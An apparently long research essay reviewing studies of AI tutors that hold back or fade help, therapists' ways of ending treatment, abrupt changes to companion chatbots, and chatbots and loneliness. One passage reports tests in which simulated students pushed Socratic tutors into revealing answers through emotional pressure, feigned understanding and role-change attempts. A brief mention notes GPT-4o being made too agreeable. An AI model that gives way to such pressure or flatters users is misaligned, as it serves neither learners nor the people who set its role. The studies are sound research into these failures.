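*Scaffolding student understanding in small group work* (2019) looked at what pupils did after the teacher had moved on. Pupils who used the teacher's support in their later work were more likely to answer accurately, but pupils were no more likely to use support that had been contingent. A closer reading of the lessons suggested that some teachers had withdrawn contingent support at the wrong moment. Contingent support worked best when teachers then faded it gradually.

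These studies offer stronger evidence for removing the steps of a well-understood procedure one by one than for the contingent shift rule, which raises help after each failure and lowers it after each success. A designer who built that rule into an assistant could not assume that its users would learn more.

### What an assistant would need

The teachers and programs in these studies had the advantage of teaching a known skill and being able to observe the learner's attempts. Their goal was for the learner to end up working alone, and the learner had at least gone along with that. An upcoming test also set in advance when the help would end.

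The student's assistant has some of these advantages. Algebra is a well-defined skill, her school wants her to learn it, and Thursday's test sets a deadline. But she pastes in the questions without her attempts at them, so the assistant has no work of hers to adjust its help to. Even if it asks her to try first, she may ignore the request or write about something else. Hou and colleagues point out that the contingent shift rule assumes the learner will answer, and a tutor working through text can't rely on that. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of judging when to withdraw AI support the "fading" problem, and notes that human teachers share it.

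A student using an AI assistant may not share the goal of needing less help. If the assistant answers her question with another question, she can switch to a different assistant, whereas a pupil in a classroom usually can't dismiss a teacher who does the same. And unless the assistant keeps a record of earlier sessions, it has to start each evening at the same level of help. It could then respond well to every mistake within a conversation and still give her as much help in June as in October.

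The accountant could probably learn to write her scripts from a series of faded examples. Each script has clear steps, and the assistant could check her attempts by running them. But she doesn't want to learn, so there is no shared goal and no reason to set an end date.

The man's case is the hardest to fit to these methods. He might well agree that he wants to stop asking whether his partner loves him, but there are no steps to remove one at a time and no test that would end the help. Success would be an evening when he felt the doubt and let it pass without asking anyone. The assistant would receive no message that evening, but it would also receive none if he had spent the evening asking his partner the same question.

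## Do AI tutors that hold back or fade help leave people more capable?

Researchers have tested language-model tutors on schoolchildren, university students and working programmers. Some withhold answers, and a few adjust their help to what the learner does. Holding back help annoys people and slows them down, so it is worth doing only if ordinary assistants leave people less capable.

### What unrestricted help costs

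The best-known evidence that AI tutors that hold back or fade help leave people more capable comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. According to the news site PsyPost, the trial involved four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was the same model with added instructions to protect learning, and a third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

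*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper, reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. On the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its students' lead in practice did not carry over to the exam.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults learning a skill for work. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, the engineers wrote two features with Trio, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. InfoQ, a software news site, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without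 it. The gap was widest on debugging, which people need to catch an assistant's mistakes. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Unrestricted help does not always leave people less capable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it in supervised sessions, with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that among the 211 participants, those who had used AI while learning did better on a later test without it. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of it remained a week later. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*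 (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found a benefit among 334 university students preparing for an exam.

The way people used the assistant may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains were largest among students who had asked for explanations, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin's engineers also remembered more if they had asked questions about the code. In both experiments people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may just have been more eager to learn. The student who pastes in her algebra and asks for answers resembles the people who did worse. But an assistant that held back from everyone would also frustrate those already learning from its explanations.

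### A tutor that gives way one decision at a time

Most tutors built on language models withhold the same things from every learner. Hou and colleagues built CoMeT, a tutor that varies its help during a conversation. It appears beside a code editor and helps people with short Python programming tasks.

For each task, the researchers list in advance the decisions that the program depends on, which they call decision points. One task is a bus-fare calculator. Its instructions don't settle every case, so the learner has to decide, for example, whether a trip at exactly 9:00 counts as peak time. If the learner asks for help with that decision, or asks CoMeT to write the program before making it, CoMeT starts up a ladder of hints. For the 9:00 decision, the ladder might look like this:

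| Rung | What CoMeT does | With the bus fare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the decision and points to where the answer lies | Asks what a passenger at 9:00 pays, and points to the line about peak hours |
| 2 | Repeats the question with a specific hint | Asks whether "until 9:00" includes 9:00 itself |
| 3 | Works through a smaller problem of the same kind | Shows how a museum that is free "until 10:00" treats someone arriving at 10:00, and asks the learner to apply the idea |
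| End | Concedes the decision | Chooses peak time, explains why and writes the code on that basis |

After each reply from the learner, CoMeT chooses the next rung as follows:

- If the learner has used the help, the next rung is 1.
- If CoMeT gave help and the learner did not use it, the next rung is one higher.
- Otherwise, for instance after a simple question that CoMeT can just answer, the rung stays the same.

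This is a version of the contingent shift rule, except that one success takes the learner back to the lightest hint. People can't restart the count by changing what they ask for, so someone who asks for help twice and then tells CoMeT to just write the code is on the third rung. When CoMeT concedes, it gives up only that decision and starts the next one from the first rung. It also has an emergency exit for learners who say they are giving up or who have gone through too many rounds of hints.

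The accountant might welcome some of this. She doesn't want to learn Python, but when two spreadsheets list different addresses for a customer, she may be the only person who knows which is right. She would have less patience for a worked example about museums. The final step would be plainly wrong for the man. CoMeT can settle the 9:00 question for someone who can't, but an assistant should not give him three hints and then decide whether he leaves his partner.

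Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with an unrestricted tutor and with one that only asked questions but had the same emergency exit as CoMeT. Each of 131 adults did three programming tasks, one with each tutor, and the order of the tutors varied. All three tutors ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| | Unrestricted | Question-only | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to write something | 51% | 24% | 50% |
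| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
| Learner's messages per session | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

People put in about as much effort with CoMeT as with the question-only tutor, but they found CoMeT less frustrating and it did far more for them. About one in sixteen CoMeT sessions ended with everything given away, compared with about one in six for the question-only tutor.

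That last comparison is less strict than it sounds, because the researchers counted a surrender for these two tutors only when the emergency exit opened, but for the unrestricted tutor they counted every session in which it wrote the complete program. CoMeT also wrote complete programs in the chat, about 0.9 per session, as many as the unrestricted tutor. It usually held back decisions until the learner had made them or run out of hints. That is good practice for someone learning to plan a program, but someone who needs to learn to write the code could still leave most of the writing to CoMeT.

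Hou and colleagues did not measure what people could do later without the tutor. Each participant had a single session, and the analysis included only those who completed all three tasks. People rated their ability to do the task alone slightly higher after using CoMeT (3.33 out of 5, against 3.13 and 3.15), but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers say the next step is a course-long study with a delayed test taken without CoMeT.

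The experiment provides some evidence about when a tutor can safely reduce its help. A teacher waits for a correct answer before reducing help, but people often didn't answer CoMeT's questions. The researchers examined 515 occasions when CoMeT had returned to the first rung, and only 282 of them followed an answer. On most of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program without comment. Long, detailed replies were no better a sign than short ones. Relevance to the decision at hand mattered more, as CoMeT later had to concede 29% of the open decisions after relevant replies and 40% after others. An assistant could therefore reduce its help for our student when she fixes the right line of algebra, even if she ignores its question. But this measure covers only the rest of one session, and a decision that CoMeT never had to concede is weak evidence that the learner could make a similar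 one next month.

### How withholding fails

Learners often get around a tutor that holds back. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off the guardrails when given a control to do so. In another study, pupils with a question-only tutor went from doing the minimum to refusing to continue. A third found that students rated a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions, as less helpful than direct help and learned no more from it.

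Tests of AI tutors can understate how much students ignore a tutor's hints and questions, because the students in the tests are unusually cooperative. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, used a language model to score 9,490 conversations for how far students went along with these prompts, from −1 (ignored them) to +1. Average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in four datasets that developers use to test tutors, many of them with simulated students. Real students using two university chatbots instructed to scaffold averaged 0.36 and 0.30. Students cooperated only slightly more when the chatbot scaffolded more.

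Neagu and colleagues don't treat every refusal as a failure to learn. A student who has been stuck for hours may know that she needs a direct answer, but the conversation alone often doesn't show whether she has been stuck that long or just opened the homework.

Even if the student stays, the tutor may stop holding back, which Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call scaffolding collapse in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*. They had one model play a student trying to extract the answer and another judge whether the tutor had collapsed. A tutor counted as collapsed if it revealed the answer, explained too much, stopped asking questions, left a mistake uncorrected or dropped the role of tutor. The main tutor was Qwen3-8B, a small open model instructed to teach by questioning. When the simulated student kept asking for the answer, the tutor collapsed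 in 68% of maths conversations, after about eight turns on average. Pretending to have understood, applying emotional pressure and trying to change the tutor's role each worked about a third of the time.

The researchers' remedy is to train the tutor in two stages. It first learns to imitate conversations in which a tutor keeps asking questions, and they save a frozen copy of the result. They then train it on pairs of replies to the same message, one that continues to guide the student and one that collapses, to make the first more likely. They give early collapses more weight because these spoil more of the conversation.

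They also train the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a reply. In the frozen copy, guiding and collapsing replies produced different states, and the states began drifting towards collapse before the tutor actually gave way. The second stage therefore penalises the tutor if the two kinds of state become harder to tell apart than they were in the frozen copy. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

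Total = imitation + 0.4 × preference + 0.6 × separation

Under the same repeated requests, the trained tutor collapsed in 32% of maths conversations and 24% to 31% in four other subjects. It lasted more than nine turns on average before collapsing, and was needlessly defensive in only 2% to 3% of conversations. This is a large improvement over instructions alone. But the best of the other trained tutors collapsed in 38% of maths conversations, and with 100 test problems per subject, the six-point difference could easily be chance. Every student was simulated, and Shao and colleagues did not measure learning because they aimed to stop collapse rather than improve teaching.

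Unlike this trained tutor, CoMeT is also designed to concede a decision after three failed hints, which Shao and colleagues' judge might well count as a collapse. Researchers who studied older tutoring software recommend a final hint that gives the answer, so a tutor that never collapsed could be worse for a student who was truly stuck.

### Trials in classrooms

Three randomised trials from 2026 tested AI in whole classes, and all three found gains, though of very different sizes. One of them, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), tested the Gemini assistant's Guided Learning feature with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 maths classrooms used it for two of their four weekly lessons over eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and prepared opening questions, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

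Students used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, and 69% reached the 12 hours Google had asked for. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. On tests that an outside organisation wrote and ran, the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49.

Stronger students benefited most. On Google's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. The comparison classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the guiding questions from that of the devices, pair work or the new style of lesson. A version of Gemini that gave answers freely might have done worse or about as well.

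*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains over two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths practised during daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and was instructed to give hints and ask questions without supplying answers. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 for students who took part for the whole second year. Practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains.

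Students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The education news site Chalkbeat reports that some students went off topic or tried to get the answers from Khanmigo. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students wrote no more than before. LA School Report describes a similar finding by Stanford researchers. Students were expected to use an AI tutor for two half-hour sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

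We can therefore learn little from the Tennessee trial about whether withholding answers helps people who ask for them. The trial does show that a tutor can avoid doing students' work and still make little difference. The results may have been better in Sierra Leone because teachers there made Gemini part of the lesson instead of leaving students to seek help. Other possible reasons are that the Tennessee students were all behind in maths, the group that gained least in Sierra Leone, and that many of the comparison students also practised on maths software.

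*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reported the largest gain of the three, 0.32 standard deviations (plausibly anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59), in classes whose instructors had designed their own uses of AI. The researchers measured the gain mostly with in-person, pen-and-paper exams. Instructors also shaped how students used the AI in Sierra Leone. Their involvement may have helped, but the trials differ in too many other ways for a comparison to prove it.

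### Whether the gains last

These trials compared classes that had an AI programme with classes that did not. None compared a tutor that reduced its help over the weeks with one that kept it constant. Woollaston and colleagues recommend that tutors remove intermediate steps as a student becomes faster and more accurate, but they did not test this design.

The closest study looked at what students did after a tutor stopped guiding them. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026), students in a graduate robotics course used one of two tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. One tutor asked Socratic questions, and the other made students improve their requests before it would answer. The Socratic group got less of the task done in the first session. By the third, the two groups did equally well on the task, and the Socratic group improved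 more between the tests before and after that session, though it had started with lower scores and so had more room to improve.

For the next three weeks, students worked on a project and could use a chatbot without restrictions. Of the 29 students from the Socratic group who used it, 13 mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. This is some evidence that how a tutor helps can affect how people use AI afterwards. But the students were still relying on a chatbot, and the researchers did not compare how well individuals in the two groups could work without one at the end of the project. Students also rated the Socratic tutor lower for helping them learn, so training on their ratings would have favoured the other tutor.

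Oreopoulos and Low describe a small companion experiment that did include a later test. The researchers randomly varied whether students in one class had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after making a mistake. Students with the tutor did better on the next question, but the benefit a week later was small and could have been due to chance.

CoMeT shows that developers can make an assistant's help depend on what the learner does, and Bastani and colleagues' trial shows that guardrails can prevent much of the harm from unrestricted help. The classroom programmes also improved students' test scores. No one has tested whether fading an AI tutor's help makes people more independent in the long run. Researchers could give one group of students a tutor that fades its help month by month and another group the same tutor without fading, then test both without the tutor at the end of the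 year and again after the summer.

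## How do therapists end treatment, and what carries over to an assistant?

A teacher can use an exam to check whether a student still needs help. Therapists also plan for people to manage alone, but they have no exam for deciding when to stop. If the man who asks every night whether his partner loves him saw a therapist, he and the therapist would start preparing early for the end of treatment.

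### A planned ending

The therapist and client would first agree on goals that the client could check, such as a week without asking anyone for reassurance. Every few sessions they would review his progress, perhaps with a short questionnaire. As he improved, the therapist might see him every two weeks and then once a month, so that he coped alone for longer but could still discuss anything that had gone wrong.

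When the client got through a bad evening, the therapist would point out what he had done to manage it, because if he thought the therapist had cured him, he would have good reason to fear the last session. Towards the end of treatment, they would write down the early signs of a relapse, such as rereading old messages for hidden meanings, and what he would do about each one. At the last session, they would say goodbye and agree on how he could return if he needed to.

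Therapists from very different schools end treatment in much this way. In 2017 Norcross, Zimmerman, Greenberg and Swift published a survey of 65 experts from six schools, including psychoanalysts and cognitive-behavioural therapists, about 80 possible tasks for ending treatment. The researchers' summary, published by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, groups the tasks the experts endorsed under eight headings, most of which appear in the man's plan above. The experts also favoured talking about the sense of loss and telling clients that problems are a normal part of life, which might keep the man from treating his next bad week as a failure. Another suggestion was to schedule breaks before the end so that the client can try life without therapy and notice any problems, which is the closest therapy comes to testing unassisted performance.

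The survey recorded what experts consider important, so it can't show that clients do better after such an ending. *Ending Therapy* (Bhatia, 2017) points out that there is little research on the subject.

### The duty to stop

Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) also requires psychologists in the United States to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. They may also stop if the client, or someone close to the client, threatens them. Before ending therapy, they should normally discuss this with the client and suggest other providers where appropriate.

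The Trust, an insurer, applies the same thinking to people a psychologist turns away after a first assessment. Its *Client Termination* advises telling them promptly, explaining why, referring them elsewhere and helping with the move if necessary.

Under this rule, a psychologist could not keep seeing a recovered client just because the client enjoyed the sessions and paid on time. *Termination and Abandonment*, from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, discusses psychologists' duty to stop alongside their duty not to abandon clients. Rewarding an assistant for engagement leaves out the duty to stop, and rewarding it for less use instead would leave out the duty not to abandon users.

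### Fixed and open endings

The standard doesn't explain how to recognise that a client no longer needs therapy, and therapists have long disagreed about whether to set an end date in advance. *Analysis Terminable and Interminable* (Freud, 1937) describes a wealthy young Russian who arrived in Vienna completely helpless, with a private doctor and an attendant. A few years of analysis restored much of his independence, but then he stopped improving. Freud thought the patient had become too comfortable to want to finish, and announced that the coming year would be the last, whatever happened. Once the patient believed this, he made rapid progress. He left in the summer of 1914, and Freud considered him permanently cured.

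Freud's patient was not cured, and he returned towards the end of the war for several more months of treatment. He later needed short courses with one of Freud's pupils. Freud called setting a deadline for treatment a "blackmailing device" that works only if the analyst chooses the right moment. A deadline may bring out some of the patient's difficulties and bury the rest, and an analyst who extends it loses the patient's trust. Freud regarded ending treatment as a practical matter. The patient should no longer be suffering from the symptoms, and the analyst should see no reason to fear their return. He thought that even analysts should go back into analysis every five years or so.

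Later therapists made deadlines routine by fixing the number of sessions at the start, often because an insurer or a research trial required it. De Geest and Meganck (2019) reviewed 28 studies of this in *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies*. Two trials compared 8 sessions with 16. By the eighth session, symptoms of depression had improved more in people who were about to finish than in people who were halfway through, which suggests that a deadline makes people work faster. But in one of these trials, 40% of clients had fewer relationship problems after 16 sessions, compared with 18% after 8. About 43% of clients in each group of that trial thought they had had too few sessions. Everyone in both trials had a deadline, so the trials don't show how people would have done without one.

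A strict deadline seems a poor fit for the man because his trouble concerns a relationship, and the shorter treatment did worse for relationship problems. De Geest and Meganck also report that time-limited therapy is thought unsuitable for some obsessional patients and for people with strong dependency needs, who may find it hard to form and end a relationship with a therapist quickly.

Without a strict limit, many clients seem to stay until they feel well enough and then leave. Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006) call this reaching a "good-enough level" in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*. They studied 1,472 people who had started therapy with clinical levels of distress. Of those who attended a single session, 88% recovered, compared with 62% of those who attended twelve. This is probably because people who improve quickly leave early, so more of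 those who stay are people who improve slowly.

Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Good-Enough Level (GEL) Literature*, reviewed 15 studies covering 114,123 people and found no overall link between the length of treatment and its outcome. They recommend adjusting the length to each client within limits set by research. Only one study randomly assigned people to different lengths of treatment, so the review doesn't show that those who stayed for twenty sessions would have done as well with five. *Duration of psychotherapy has little association with outcome* reports that the largest study counted only planned endings and left out 4,716 people who had filled in the outcome questionnaire but whose therapy ended without a planned ending. People who gave up in disappointment would mostly have been among those left out.

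### Dropout and relapse

Clients often leave therapy before they are better. *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy* (Swift and Greenberg, 2012) combined 669 studies of 83,834 adults and found that 19.7% had dropped out. A 1993 review had put the figure at 47%.

The figure depends partly on how researchers define dropping out. Some count everyone who attends fewer than a set number of sessions, fails to finish the programme, or misses an appointment and never returns. If the man felt better after four sessions and stopped going, he could count as a dropout under any of these definitions. Others ask the therapist's opinion or check whether the client had measurably improved before leaving.

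A developer would find a user's silence just as hard to interpret. *Beyond Usage Time* (Meyer, Betz and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may use a therapy app less because they have learned its skills, and that heavy use can be a sign of distress or dependence. It cites an analysis in which improvement was greater among people who used an app a lot at first and then quickly stopped than among groups who used it more overall. Three of the four authors work for GAIA, a company in this field, and would benefit if regulators and insurers stopped treating low use as failure.

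People who recover during therapy may relapse after it ends. *Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression*, which combined 28 studies of cognitive therapy, found that 29% of people who had recovered from depression relapsed within a year and 54% within two. Compared with monitoring alone, continuing some sessions after the main treatment reduced relapse by 21% by the end of those sessions and by 29% at a later follow-up. The benefit was about half as large when the comparison group received another active treatment. A more recent review, *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression*, found that people who had taken part in prevention programmes had a 24% lower risk of relapse into depression than those who received usual care.

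Extra sessions don't always help. In *Evaluating the necessity of booster sessions in relapse prevention for depression*, Hlynsson, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2025) studied 262 people in Sweden who had completed an online treatment, randomly assigning them to eight weekly follow-up sessions or none. Two years later, more than 95% of both groups were still free of depression. With so few relapses, the extra sessions had little to prevent, and the trial fell short of the 500 participants the researchers had wanted.

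The man's problem is closer to anxiety, for which the review of prevention programmes found only two trials. In one, 5.2% of people with follow-up sessions relapsed, compared with 18.4% of those without. In the other, everyone was also coming off medication, and about two-thirds of each group relapsed. These results support giving people a way to return after treatment, but they don't show how often someone like him would need it.

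### Dependence on the therapist

Returning to treatment could also become a habit. Freud's Russian patient is an early example of someone who found treatment too comfortable to leave, but a single case can't show how common this is or how much harm it does.

Relying on the therapist in the first month may help a client stay long enough to learn something, but the evidence for this is weak. De Geest and Meganck note that most people who drop out do so in the first few sessions, and Swift and Greenberg cite a review of 11 studies in which clients with a weaker working relationship with their therapist were more likely to leave. Those studies measured the working relationship, and a client can trust a therapist completely and still manage well when the therapist is on holiday. The findings therefore support building trust early more than they support encouraging dependence.

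This suggests that an assistant shouldn't begin by turning the man away. If it refused to discuss his partner on the first night, he would probably ask another assistant, and neither assistant would have helped him stop asking.

### Withdrawing reassurance

Each answer makes the man more likely to ask again and prevents him from finding out what would happen if he went without one. His anxiety might well rise for a while and then fade, but he never waits long enough to see that. He concludes that the answer calmed him and that he will need another one tomorrow. Answers also give him new things to doubt. If the assistant tells him that his partner's messages sound affectionate, he can worry that he left out the one that didn't.

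A therapist would first try to find out why he asks. He might have OCD, he might be lonely, or his partner might really be about to leave. If it is OCD, the standard psychological treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which people deliberately face what makes them anxious without doing what they usually do to relieve the anxiety.

The two of them would agree on the steps beforehand. He might start by reading an ambiguous message and waiting ten minutes before he asked anyone about it. Once he could do that, he would wait an hour, and later until the next morning. The waiting matters more than the number of questions, because it gives him a chance to feel the anxiety fall by itself.

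He would probably ask the therapist for reassurance too. The therapist would typically acknowledge that the doubt is painful, remind him that they agreed to leave this question unanswered, and ask how he could get through the next hour, but would not study the messages and give a verdict. With his permission, the therapist might teach his partner to respond the same way, so that he doesn't take the question to his partner instead.

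A therapist can reduce reassurance without abandoning him by giving him as much attention and sympathy as before, but fewer answers to that one question. This approach would be wrong if he had good reason to ask the question. If his partner had moved half their belongings out of the flat, a therapist who kept helping him tolerate uncertainty would be keeping him from a conversation he needed to have.

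### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant could imitate much of what the therapist says, though the rest of the treatment would be harder to reproduce. The assistant could recognise the man's distress without judging his partner's feelings, suggest that he wait, and give him credit when he does. If it kept a record of earlier conversations and he agreed to let it use them, it could also point out that he had asked the same question on each of the last twelve nights.

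He and the assistant have not agreed on a treatment. He opened the assistant to ask a question, and may never have said that he wants to stop asking. The assistant has no diagnosis and has only his side of the story, so it would have to guess why he asks, and different reasons call for different responses. A therapist who guessed wrong could notice in the next session and would be answerable to a professional body. An assistant has no professional licence to lose, and standard 10.10 doesn't apply to it, though its developer may have other obligations to him.

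A therapist's time is also limited. With one fifty-minute session a week, the man has about 167 hours to practise coping alone, and nobody has to refuse him help. The assistant is available at any hour, so to create the same gaps it would have to hold back when he asked for help, which feels much more like rejection than waiting for the next session.

The man can reopen the assistant seconds after saying goodbye, so a last session would mean little. Being able to return so easily would help some people. Someone who had recovered from depression and noticed an early warning sign could go through a relapse plan that evening instead of waiting for an appointment. But for this man, opening the assistant to ask about his partner may itself be a relapse.

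The finding that clients leave once they have improved enough may not apply to assistants either. Therapy takes money and time, so people have a reason to stop once they feel better. Opening the assistant takes the user almost no money or time, and each answer relieves him without making him any better. He could keep using it every night for years, feeling each time that it had helped.

He may also use the same assistant for work emails and recipes, so ending his use of it altogether would be pointless. The assistant could instead stop giving verdicts on his partner's feelings and keep helping with everything else. This is closer to a therapist withdrawing reassurance than to the end of therapy, and it avoids the worst of the abandonment. Doing it without his consent could still be wrong.

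This model is less useful for the student because she can already learn from Thursday's test whether she can manage alone, though she too might benefit from hearing which steps she worked out herself. It doesn't apply to the accountant, who has nothing to recover from.

### Endings that nobody planned for

Companies have already ended or changed some people's relationships with an AI, for reasons largely unrelated to whether those people were ready. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from its companion app, Replika, without warning users. Italy's data protection authority had shortly before ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users said that their companion had become cold or had turned into someone else, and described their feelings as grief. Moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted suicide-prevention resources. In March Luka restored the old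 version for people who had joined before February.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first did so in August 2025, removing the model for most users on the day it launched GPT-5. Some people missed GPT-4o as a work tool, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had made the model too agreeable in April, so some of what people missed may have been its readiness to agree with them. The company brought it back for paying subscribers within days.

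In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could have meant hundreds of thousands of people. Users again protested and organised petitions. OpenAI's reversal in August may have given them hope that protesting would work. Freud warned of a similar problem in analysis, where patients stop believing in a deadline once the analyst has extended it.

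Therapists sometimes have to impose endings too. Vernon and Schweitzer interviewed seven newly qualified psychologists who had ended therapy with clients because their own training was over. They described feeling that they had abandoned people and having no choice about the timing. But their clients could at least talk about the ending with the person who was leaving, whereas Replika's users had to discuss the change with the altered companion or with one another.

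The public accounts of these events come mostly from people who were upset enough to post. They show that some users were distressed without the version they were used to, which fits the definition of dependence. They can't show how common this distress was or how long it lasted, because users who didn't mind the new model had little reason to post, and those who had no one else to talk to may not have posted either.

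## Can an assistant lead people towards other people?

Even if the man stopped asking the assistant for reassurance, he would still need someone to talk to. The assistant might encourage him to see more of his partner and friends, or talking to it might be one reason he sees so little of them. Researchers have hypothesized both effects.

The displacement hypothesis is that chatbots take up time and attention that people would otherwise give one another. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a chatbot may not provide the mutual investment and shared experience that make human relationships good for people. The stepping-stone hypothesis is that talking to chatbots gives people practice and confidence that carry over to their relationships with other people. Someone who has described a worry to a chatbot may then find it easier to describe to a friend.

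If chatbots displace contact with other people, those who use them more should later have less of that contact, and taking the chatbot away should restore some of it. If chatbots are stepping stones to contact with other people, that contact should rise after a few weeks of use and stay higher once the use stops. Chatbots could displace contact for some people and increase it for others.

A link between heavy chatbot use and little contact with other people doesn't show which caused the other. People may turn to chatbots because they have few friends, which researchers call social compensation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that users with less human support were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots.

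The other difficulty is that many studies measure loneliness, which also pushes people to seek company. If a chat relieves the man's loneliness, he may feel up to ringing a friend, or he may no longer see a reason to.

### Relief in the moment

Chatbots do relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and asked how lonely they felt before and after, on a 100-point scale:

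| How people spent 15 minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion helped about as much as another person did, though that person was a stranger recruited online, not a friend. The groups were small, with 37 to 58 people each, and the change after watching YouTube could have been due to chance.

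In a longer experiment, people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during a session. It also fell gradually over the week, but at least as fast in a comparison group who only answered the daily questions about loneliness. The experiment therefore found repeated short-term relief but no lasting benefit from the chatbot.

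The relief from loneliness came mostly from the companion's manner. In another experiment, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant built on the same model reduced it by 2.1. Whether people felt heard explained more of the difference than how competent they found the chatbot. None of these experiments measured whether people saw others more or less often afterwards.

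### A month of conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that did ask participants about their contact with other people. The researchers had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

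By the end, people were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. Everyone had used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent longer on it each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. That fits the idea that chatbot use replaces time with other people, but participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more because of it.

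In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's behaviour more closely. They found a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or taking a personal interest. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to have short conversations with it every weekday for four weeks.

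People rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with a warm version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, slightly above that of the typical model released in 2025.

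About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They would expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. This falls well short of addiction, in which people carry on despite serious harm. Participants' social health did not differ between the warm and cold versions. But everyone in this comparison talked to an AI, so it shows the effect of warmth, not the effect of having a chatbot at all.

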